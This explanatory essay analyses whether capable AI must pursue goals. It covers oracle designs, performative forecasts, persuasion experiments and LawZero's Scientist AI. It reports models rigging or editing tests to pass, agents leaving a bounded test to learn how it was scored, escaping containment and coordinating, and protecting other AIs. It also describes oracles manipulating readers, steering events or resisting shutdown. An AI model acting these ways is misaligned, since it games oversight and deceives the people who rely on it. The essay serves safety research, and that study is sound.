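Nate Soares thinks the ability to do difficult things is hard to separate from the tendency to pursue goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he considers tasks such as new large-scale engineering projects, in which surprises keep arising. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. He calls this "wanting" the outcome, without making any claim about feelings or internal states.

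His example is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

Soares adds that a system's target needn't be the one its developers trained it for. Human evolution selected for having many descendants, but people came to want good meals and friends who admire them, and invented birth control. If a system became excellent at overcoming obstacles while aiming at the wrong target, an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle to overcome.

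A commenter on the post objected that this definition includes systems that aren't dangerous. A language model asked how to achieve X can suggest ways around each obstacle, and will do the same for Y if asked about Y, so what it "wants" changes with the question. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system having wants that people can't control by changing the prompt. On this view, one can accept that good planners "want" things in Soares's sense without accepting that they have lasting aims of their own.

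Defenders of Soares's position reply that useful plans are often too big to write down in advance. Even in chess, an oracle can't list all its moves before the game starts, because the right move depends on what the opponent does. In biology, a researcher has to digest each surprising result before knowing what to try next. An oracle asked for a complete plan might therefore recommend running another reasoning system as events unfold, or ask its users to keep returning with new observations. In either case, the safety problem would move to whatever does the continuing work. Critics answer that asking many times isn't obviously different from asking once. (That depends on how people connect the answers to actions, which is a question for P4.)

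The kind of obstacle also matters. An engineer building a factory has to deal with late suppliers, bad weather and people who object to the project, while a system designing the factory on paper only has to deal with calculations that don't work out. Both may need to persist for a long time, but the designer can overcome all its obstacles by thinking differently. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that consist of steering events in the world, and much weaker for proofs and designs.

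In a review published with the post, the reviewer mentions oracle AIs as one of three possible solutions. The other two are giving the system a strong enough desire to act with integrity and shaping its desires so that treachery never appeals to it. The reviewer thinks all three face many challenges, but still treats it as possible in principle to avoid systems that autonomously pursue long-term goals, which is close to what P2 claims.

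### A generator that explores and an estimator that judges

LawZero proposes dividing the work of thinking between two components. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a generator with considerable freedom produces hypotheses, arguments and explanations, and an estimator then assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator screens its output.

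They compare this to the theory of proof systems, in which a powerful but untrusted prover supplies a proof and a weaker but reliable verifier checks it. The check doesn't depend on how the prover found the proof or why it chose that one.

In their July 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues call the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor. The Predictor can answer a question immediately, or it can average over statements that the Explainer generates. The Explainer does the creative part, and the Predictor determines how much each statement affects the answer. To use invented numbers again, suppose the Predictor's immediate estimate is that an unproved conjecture has a 50% chance of being true. The Explainer then generates a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor gives the sketch a 90% chance of being sound. If the sketch is sound, the conjecture is certainly true. If not, the Predictor gives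 the conjecture a 40% chance. The new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94.

Under this proposal, most of the argument from search to agency still holds, because the generator has to choose promising lines of thought. But this goal-directed search can take place in a component with very few ways to affect the world, while a component without goals decides what to believe.

How well this works depends on how easily the estimator can check an answer. A dishonest generator can do little except waste time when the answer is a formal proof. But for a thirty-year economic plan, it could supply ten true considerations in favour and leave out the two against, and the estimator would have to detect the bias in that selection. The generator's statements can also bypass the estimator, because the system can show them to users as an explanation of its answer. A persuasive argument might influence a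 reader even when the probability beside it is low.

In an appendix titled "Capability without goal-directedness", Bengio and colleagues address the objection that competitive AI systems must actively run experiments, gather information, ask targeted questions and adapt as they go, using tools in loops that look a lot like planning. They reply that the whole system can do these things without the Predictor becoming an agent. People can do them, or developers can put them in a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model that outsiders can inspect.

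They set conditions for using tools. A tool may be used only to reduce the error on the current question, and its output may enter the Predictor only as information. New documents must go through the same processing as the original data, which records who claimed what. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, developers should define its success as better predictions rather than as an effect in the world. Training the Predictor itself on feedback from its interactions would break the conditions that the safety argument depends on.

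These rules sensibly allow a system to run a simulation because the result bears on the question, but not to alter what it is predicting. They still need a limit on computing to keep the task bounded. The appendix also leaves the competitive worry largely unanswered. It explains how a system could gather information without an agentic Predictor, but does not measure how such a system would compare with an ordinary agent. The design of a Scientist AI with tools or full agentic abilities is outside the paper's scope.

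### What training on checkable answers rewards

Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model makes several attempts at each question. The program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

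In a common version, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each step in a successful attempt then gets a signal of +0.75, and each step in a failed attempt gets −0.25. Nobody has to label the useful steps. Habits such as checking a calculation or dropping a bad approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

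This is good evidence that finding hard answers involves choosing thoughts for their results, because the training rewards that. It is much weaker evidence for open-ended goals. When the answer key is fixed, the reward depends only on whether the answer matches it, so nothing that happens after marking affects the reward.

A system that can alter the tests used to mark its work has a way to pass without solving the problem. If Anyone Builds It quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in early 2025. In coding tasks, the model occasionally passed tests by returning the expected values directly instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it modified the tests. Searching for a way to pass had led it to change its surroundings. A maths model that can only submit a number can't do this, but a model working on large software projects usually can, because editing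 files is part of the job.

### Measurements of goal-directedness

If goal-directedness were simply a side effect of ability, more capable models would always be more goal-directed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the two separately. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

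GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 14 cm high, and a model would build one of 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities. If the model builds one of 16 cm, it scores 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers also tested measuring on its own, then simulated the towers each model would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. Other tasks tested planning, carrying out a plan despite interruptions, and all of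 these skills together.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at carrying out a plan when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

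The order of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model and is distinct from ability. This is encouraging for P2. However, a low score also means that a model did worse than it could have. An answerer that skips a second measurement will be less accurate, so some persistence is useful. The persistence in these tests served a very small goal, such as building one tower from five blocks.

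Everitt and colleagues measured how strongly models pursued the goal in the prompt, not whether they had other goals from training. They also tried models that reason at length, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's responses. The results therefore cover models from early 2025 without extended reasoning, and can't show whether later training for long tasks has made models more goal-directed.

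*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* gives Soares some support. It examines whether simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability can predict scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit the idea that long tasks require a system to keep adjusting its approach, but newer models tend to be better at most things, which could also produce a high correlation. A system can also persist until a software fault is fixed without wanting anything afterward.

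### Why general agents need world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Here, a "world model" is a set of probabilities for what will happen next after each action in each situation. The term has other meanings, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

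The proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a machine has a button that works 70% of the time. Someone has the agent press it ten times and lets it choose between two goals. The first is for the button to work at most five times, and the second is for it to work more than five times. A competent agent chooses the second. If the dividing line moves from five to nine, it chooses the first. The switching point reveals roughly how often the button works, even if the agent never states a probability.

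Let *P* be the true probability of some outcome, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an outcome with a 50% chance and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.75 when *n* is 2, which is too loose to be of much use. It falls to 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

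The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that an agent can only partly observe, and to less general agents. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

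All this shows that capable agents need knowledge of the world. Refuting P2 would require showing the converse, that a system with enough knowledge of the world must be an agent, which the theorem doesn't do. A weather model can contain very good probabilities for tomorrow's weather without trying to bring about any particular weather. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as "essentially world models". They also explain that planning requires both a world model and a goal, and that a world model doesn't supply the goal.

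They do warn that some parts of the world are too complex or unpredictable to model well in advance, so an agent has to learn about them through interaction, which a purely passive predictor can't do. An oracle would depend on people for this, which might slow its learning but gives it no need for an open-ended goal.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would compare two systems on hard research questions whose answers are known to the examiners but unpublished. One system would search within a fixed computing budget and stop when it had answered. The other could decide to gather more data, get more computing power and keep working with no set limit. The second would probably do better, but that alone wouldn't count against P2. The researchers would then have to give the first system the same data and computing power the second had obtained. If the gap closed, the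 advantage would have come from the extra resources, which people can provide. If a large gap remained, and repeated tests traced it to the second system's open-ended pursuit of accuracy, that would be strong evidence against P2.

Researchers could also test the bounded system while it works, by giving it an unauthorised way to extend its budget or prevent an interruption and checking whether the system uses it. They could also ask for the best way to achieve X, then for the best way to prevent X, and compare the quality of the answers. A system that planned well for X but repeatedly gave poor advice on preventing it might have a preference of its own. Researchers would also need to extend the measurements by Everitt and colleagues to reasoning models and to goals that nobody put in the prompt.

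Someone could also settle the matter by proving that any system able to answer sufficiently hard questions within a reasonable budget must have preferences that last beyond the question. Richens and colleagues could prove their theorem because they had exact definitions of an agent, a goal and a world model. The argument from search to agency doesn't yet have an equally exact definition of a hard question.

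## What "answer accurately" would reward

Thinking hard about a question doesn't by itself give a system an open-ended goal, but the goal of answering accurately might. At least three different objectives fit that phrase:

- Lifetime accuracy: give as many correct answers as possible, over all time.
- Realised score: get the best possible score on this question once people know the outcome.
- Evidential probability: report the probability that the evidence supports.

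For many questions, the three objectives lead to the same answer. If someone asks how likely it is that a bank that closed in 2019 had hidden losses, nothing the system writes can change what happened, so the forecast that should score best is also the one the evidence supports. The objectives reward different behavior when an answer can affect the event it describes, or when the system can affect something besides its answer.

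Lifetime accuracy is an open-ended goal, since more time and more computers always mean more correct answers, and it leads to the usual instrumental subgoals. A system with this goal would also do best on easy questions. In the time it takes to work out how one protein folds, it could answer a billion sums, so it would gain if people stopped asking about proteins. Scoring the percentage of correct answers instead of the number would remove the benefit of volume, but the system would still score higher if people asked easy questions.

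A system that aims for its realised score has nothing left to gain once the score is in. However, this goal doesn't limit how the system gets the score. The system could make the event easier to predict or, if a person does the scoring, make that person easier to satisfy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that agents went far outside a bounded test that OpenAI had set them, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

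A system that aims only to report the evidential probability gains nothing from either kind of influence, because the evidence fixes the target before the system answers. It also gains nothing from extra resources, as long as people fix the data and the amount of calculation too. One complication is that the answer may itself be part of the evidence about what will happen.

### A report that makes itself true

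*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives an example that Yudkowsky credits to a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that there isn't one, that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

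Yudkowsky uses the example to show what could go wrong if designers score an oracle on how accurately people understand its predictions. In his account, if they instead score it on the patient's outcome, the oracle might say something false because acting on it would lead to whatever the program defines as good. If they score it on how happy people are, it has a reason to persuade people to take drugs. He doesn't claim that any of these failures is certain, but he argues that "just make suggestions" is still an English phrase, so somebody has to write down what the program will maximise.

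The story isolates the problem with scoring answers afterwards, although most patients would get a second opinion, and the system would have to foresee the patient's reaction and choose its answer for that reason. Suppose nine out of ten people with this disease recover with treatment. A system reporting the evidential probability would say so. A system aiming for a high realised score would compare the two replies and might choose the one that leaves less doubt about the outcome.

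### Scoring a forecast by squared error

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One common rule is squared error. Let *q* be the forecast probability of an event, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is (*q* − *x*)², and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance loses 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

If the true probability is *p* and the forecast can't change it, the expected loss is

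*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which falls to zero when *q* = *p*. The honest forecast therefore has the lowest expected loss, and statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Developers use another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, to train language models to predict text.

The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.0475 for an event with a 5% or 95% chance, and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can't influence the event can't change this term, but one who can influence the event gains by making it more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that every strictly proper rule gives better expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. To illustrate where this could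 lead, the paper repeats the example that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

### A forecast that breaks a bank

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. A newspaper that forecasts a bank failure may cause one, because readers withdraw their money. Suppose that a forecast *q* makes the bank fail with probability

*f*(*q*) = 0.05 + 0.9*q*

The numbers are invented, but the equation is a case of the "drift" model that Chan (2022) uses for self-fulfilling forecasts in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The bank still has a 5% chance of failing if the newspaper says that failure is impossible, and the chance rises to 95% if it says that failure is certain.

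Only one forecast remains true after people have read it. Setting *q* = 0.05 + 0.9*q* gives 0.1*q* = 0.05, so *q* = 0.5. To find the expected loss of any forecast, replace *p* with *f*(*q*):

*L*(*q*) = *f*(*q*)(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *f*(*q*))*q*²

Multiplying out the squares, the terms in *f*(*q*)*q*² cancel:

*L*(*q*) = *f*(*q*) − 2*q* *f*(*q*) + *q*²

Substituting 0.05 + 0.9*q* for *f*(*q*) gives

*L*(*q*) = 0.05 + 0.9*q* − 0.1*q* − 1.8*q*² + *q*² = 0.05 + 0.8*q* − 0.8*q*²

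| Forecast of failure | Chance of failure once people read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The self-consistent forecast has the highest expected loss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both slightly wrong, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected loss, but they make the bank much more predictable, which reduces the rest of the loss from 0.25 to 0.0475. A system that tries to optimise its realised score will therefore choose one of the extremes.

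In this example the score doesn't favour either extreme, so the system is indifferent to whether the bank survives. Changing the 0.05 in the equation to 0.06 is enough to break the tie, because a forecast of 0% then has an expected loss of 0.06 and a forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.04. The system would then announce that the bank is certain to fail, and the bank would fail 96% of the time, even though nobody gave the system a reason to prefer that outcome.

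The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose *f*(*q*) = 0.49 + 0.3*q*. The self-consistent forecast is 70%, but the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 85%, which gives the bank a 74.5% chance of failing. Chan proves that in his drift model, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster can improve its expected score by moving slightly away from an honest forecast, unless that forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%.

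Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, reach a similar result for a much broader class of relationships between forecasts and events. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the distance between two points in space, each representing a set of five probabilities. These were toy cases in which forecasts often strongly influenced the outcomes, so they don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

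For many scientific questions, the answer doesn't influence the outcome in this way. A forecast that a compound will work doesn't change its chemistry. But forecasts about banks, elections, prices and wars can affect what happens because people react to them, and governments very much want good answers to these questions.

### How a system could come to prefer such forecasts

Developers usually train models on past events, which don't respond to forecasts. This training neither rewards nor discourages steering outcomes. A model that aims for a high realised score and a model that reports evidential probabilities will give the same answers about 2019, so developers can't distinguish them by their training records.

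Hudson lists four ways a preference for steering could arise without anyone intending it. A model might search among possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it detects that its answers can affect events. Developers might create powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustments. Or competition might select for steering, as happens when customers keep whichever forecaster did best last year.

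Competition needs the fewest assumptions about what goes on inside a model. Suppose two forecasting services each influence many banks as in the table. One always gives the self-consistent 50%, and the other, because of a bug, always rounds to 0% or 100%. The second has an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the first, so customers renew its contract. They have rewarded the model that moves events, even though neither model planned anything. This requires that forecasts be influential and that customers judge them by results alone.

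### How far answers alone can move people

A bank forecast influences people through one number, but an oracle that can write paragraphs has many more ways to influence its readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much text can influence people, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the AI or a human tried to persuade. The team, led by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, fixed its analysis plans in advance.

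In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared their change in agreement with that of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win a £1,000 prize. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

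The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters achieved a shift of 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, it averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limit cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

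Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

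The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people who rated the proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These results are reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but much less so about a bank run, which needs only a few days of alarm.

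The AI in these experiments tried to persuade people because the researchers told it to, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. The results therefore show what text can do, but not whether an oracle would use it to persuade. But a system that aims for its realised score would have a motive to do so, and Hackenburg and colleagues show that current models already have much of the ability.

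### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Thinking inside the box* with Sandberg and Bostrom, later worked with Xavier O'Rorke on two designs that take away the reward for manipulating readers. He discusses both in a forum post, *Oracle paper*. The counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. It works like this:

1. A questioner, Alice, asks something, and the oracle writes an answer that nobody can see yet.
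2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so with a small probability ε, such as 1 in 100.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody reads it. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, an automatic system scores the answer, and the oracle receives its reward.
4. If the device doesn't hide the answer, Alice reads it, and the oracle receives no reward that depends on what follows.

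When the oracle writes an answer, it has no information about whether anyone will read it. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the bank would have an 8% chance of failing if the newspaper published no forecast. The oracle's best answer is then 8%, because that has the lowest expected squared error in the hidden cases, and extreme forecasts no longer score better. But if the newspaper prints the 8%, the equation gives a 12.2% chance of failure, so the forecast its readers see is 4.2 percentage points too low.

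People often want a warning to tell them what would happen if they never received it. A health ministry would like to know how far an epidemic would spread if the ministry heard nothing and carried on as usual, so that it can do something else. In the disease example, the oracle would have to predict how the patient would fare if they never saw the report, so it would not be rewarded for driving them to despair.

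The design doesn't work for questions whose answers can only be scored after somebody uses them. If Alice asks for a better battery and the answer is hidden, nobody can build the battery to test it, so the oracle can't earn a reward for a good answer. An automatic laboratory might get around this in some cases, and a program can check a formal proof without anyone reading it. The design is also little use for predicting what will happen if people follow the oracle's own advice. With ε at 1 in 100, a hundred questions produce on average only one score to learn from, and Alice has to manage without an answer once.

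Without an answer, Alice will want to ask again. If she reads the second answer and acts on it, the oracle's first answer has to predict a world influenced by the second. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that for *n* questions the oracle would be assuming an event with probability ε*ⁿ*, in which every answer vanishes and Alice probably becomes very frustrated. Her strange behaviour would then affect every forecast. With ε at 1 in 100 and five questions, the probability is one in ten billion. Armstrong would rather make ε smaller than let her ask again.

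Another commenter imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative message every time. Alice would eventually read it, and the oracle could then take control and give itself as much reward as it liked. Armstrong answered that the reward is episodic, covering only a limited period, and that if Alice is going to read the message, the period ends before she reads it. An oracle that maximises this reward has no long-term goals. The commenter asked whether this assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward, and that they can define the reward and train the oracle episode by episode.

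His reply works if the oracle ends up caring about the reward as defined. Whether training reliably has that result is the question in P3, and a cleverly designed reward doesn't settle it. Another objection applies even to an oracle with no long-term interests. If it believes that other oracles reason as it does, its own decision to send a manipulative message is evidence that an earlier oracle also sent one, took power and is about to set it free. Sending the message can therefore look attractive even if the message has no effect.

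### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong's other design lets Alice read every answer but restricts how much an answer can convey:

1. People write a short list of possible answers, leaving out any that would be dangerous to act on.
2. The oracle picks one item from the list.
3. Alice reads it and acts on it, and the oracle receives a reward based on how things turn out within a limited period.

Choosing from *n* items conveys at most log₂ *n* bits of information. That is 3.3 bits for the chemist's ten compounds, while a page of English contains thousands. The answer "Compound 7" is too short to contain a frightening story, a persuasive argument or a hidden message to another machine. In the persuasion experiments, shorter and slower replies reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, which fits the idea that less text means less influence. But cutting replies to about 55 words isn't nearly enough,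 because the AI still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did.

The limit doesn't stop the oracle from choosing an item for the effect it will have. A forecast in whole percentages is a choice from 101 items, or 6.7 bits, but the list includes 0% and 100%, so the oracle could still cause a bank run with its forecast. The design's safety therefore depends on how much harm the worst item people put on the list could do.

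An oracle that can only choose from a list of answers can't handle questions whose answers nobody can list in advance, such as requests for a new proof, a new battery design or an explanation of why a drug failed. People could try to get a long answer piece by piece, but the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions can convey up to 1,000 bits, enough for a short letter. The design then depends on the oracle treating each question separately and not planning across questions.

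In return, people can score the answers they use. The chemist can test the compound the oracle picked and reward the oracle if the compound works. The counterfactual oracle can be rewarded this way only when the laboratory chooses a compound without seeing the oracle's answer. Choosing among existing candidates is a large part of drug development, so this design would still be useful there. It would be poor at scientific research, though, because it can't suggest anything that people haven't already thought of.

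### Changing the scoring rule

Later researchers have tried to keep ordinary, readable forecasts and change how people score them. Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and penalizing it if an audit finds that it misreported. Because the payment is fixed, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the event. He admits that it isn't clear how to penalize an algorithm. The audit also requires some way of knowing what the honest forecast was.

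For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if people know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events, they can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as they like. But the rule penalizes the same small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might be less accurate where the penalties are small. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can achieve the same accuracy.

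Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, and that distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few infections, and a lower one leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can still correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. This answer is also more useful, because officials can see what their choice would change. But it removes the problem only if the forecast affects infections solely through the officials' decision.

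A forecaster can still steer the decision. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, which also fits the chemist. Compound A has a 50% chance of working and compound B has a 25% chance. The laboratory will test whichever compound the system rates higher, and will score the system on the result. If the system forecasts both chances accurately, the laboratory tests A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the system gives A only a 20% chance, the laboratory tests B, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. The false forecast lowers the system's expected error, and nobody discovers that it is false because nobody tests A.

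Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each relative to the others. Suppose two predictors both rate A at 20%, and the laboratory believes the more favourable forecast for each compound. If one predictor switches to the honest 50%, the laboratory will test A. The honest predictor's expected squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one scores better by 0.09. Exaggerating B doesn't help either, because the laboratory would test B and expose the exaggeration. Steering the laboratory towards a more predictable compound improves both predictors' scores equally, so neither gains an advantage.

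He proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker chooses the best option. In a small artificial environment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. His result depends on each predictor trying to outscore the others. Two copies of one model that both had another reason to get the laboratory to test B could agree on the lie and accept a tie.

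Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about, leaving out the part of the loss that measures how unpredictable the event is. In the bank example, the loss becomes (*q* − *f*(*q*))², which is zero for the self-consistent 50% forecast and 0.0025 for either extreme, so steering no longer lowers the loss. But nobody observes *f*(*q*) directly. With two independent outcomes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that follow the same forecast, the product (*q* − *x*₁)(*q* − *x*₂) equals this loss on average. A single outcome isn't enough to estimate it, and a particular bank can fail only once.

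Developers could also keep the same score and change how a system uses it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that treat the effect of the last forecast as fixed while choosing the next one. If a first forecast of 80% makes the chance of bank failure 77%, the next forecast is 77%. That forecast makes the chance 74.3%, and the forecasts slowly approach 50%. The procedure never favours a forecast because of what it would cause, which is close to reporting the evidential probability. Bengio and colleagues similarly want LawZero's predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing answers for those effects.

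Even then, the evidence may support more than one answer. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a bank run at 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The procedure settles at 10% if it starts from a forecast below 60%, and at 90% if it starts from one above 60%. The newspaper could therefore print 90% and be right, although printing 10% would also have been right and would probably have saved the bank.

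## Training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

A scoring rule can favour honest forecasts, but training determines what kind of system produces them. P3 is the claim that developers can train a system that has no open-ended goal. LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to show how, and its design is meant to address two ways ordinary training might give a model aims that nobody chose.

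A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade, bargain, show off and protect themselves, so a model that predicts their writing well also learns how people pursue these aims in writing. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives could explain some behaviour that doesn't help with a user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI.

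Developers then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose a user wrongly concludes that he can stop taking his heart tablets, and raters prefer a warm answer that agrees with him to a blunt correction, say, 60% of the time. Training on those ratings makes the model more likely to agree, although nobody asked for a model that flatters people. The reward depends on how an answer affects a reader, so this stage teaches the model to produce effects on readers.

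Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not be able to detect in the system's answers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio asks what caused the incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had set. Those agents were working on assigned tasks, so the incidents don't show how much of their behaviour came from training to imitate human text or to win people's approval. LawZero wants to avoid both by building a system that learns from human text without imitating it and is never trained on readers' ratings.

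### Following one false sentence

Contextualisation rewrites the training text before any learning starts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, which says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The sentence would pass through the system like this:

1. The contextualiser turns the sentence into a record that the society's list stated it in 2025. The sentence is false, but the record is true.
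2. The system adds a separate statement, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", and treats its truth as unknown. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable.
3. During training, the Predictor learns to estimate how probable this statement is, given all the measurements and all the other sources in the data.
4. A user who asks whether the Earth is accelerating upward gets a probability near zero. A user who asks whether the society claims so gets a probability near one.

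Step 3 follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a statement by how much more likely the evidence would be if the statement were true than if it were false. Suppose the society would publish its sentence with probability 0.95 in either case. The ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change, and a million copies of the list don't change them either. But gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, which a flat disc rising at a single rate wouldn't explain. If such readings are 1,000 times more likely on a spinning globe, they divide the odds of the society's statement by 1,000. (The probabilities are invented.)

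In ordinary pretraining, each copy of a sentence makes the model more likely to repeat it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if flat-Earth claims flooded the internet, a contextualised model would mainly learn more about the people who make them. Recording the source helps with true claims too, because accounts from a thousand independent witnesses are much better evidence than a thousand copies of one account.

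Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, including "Hello!" and "Red is the best color", which don't claim anything about the world.

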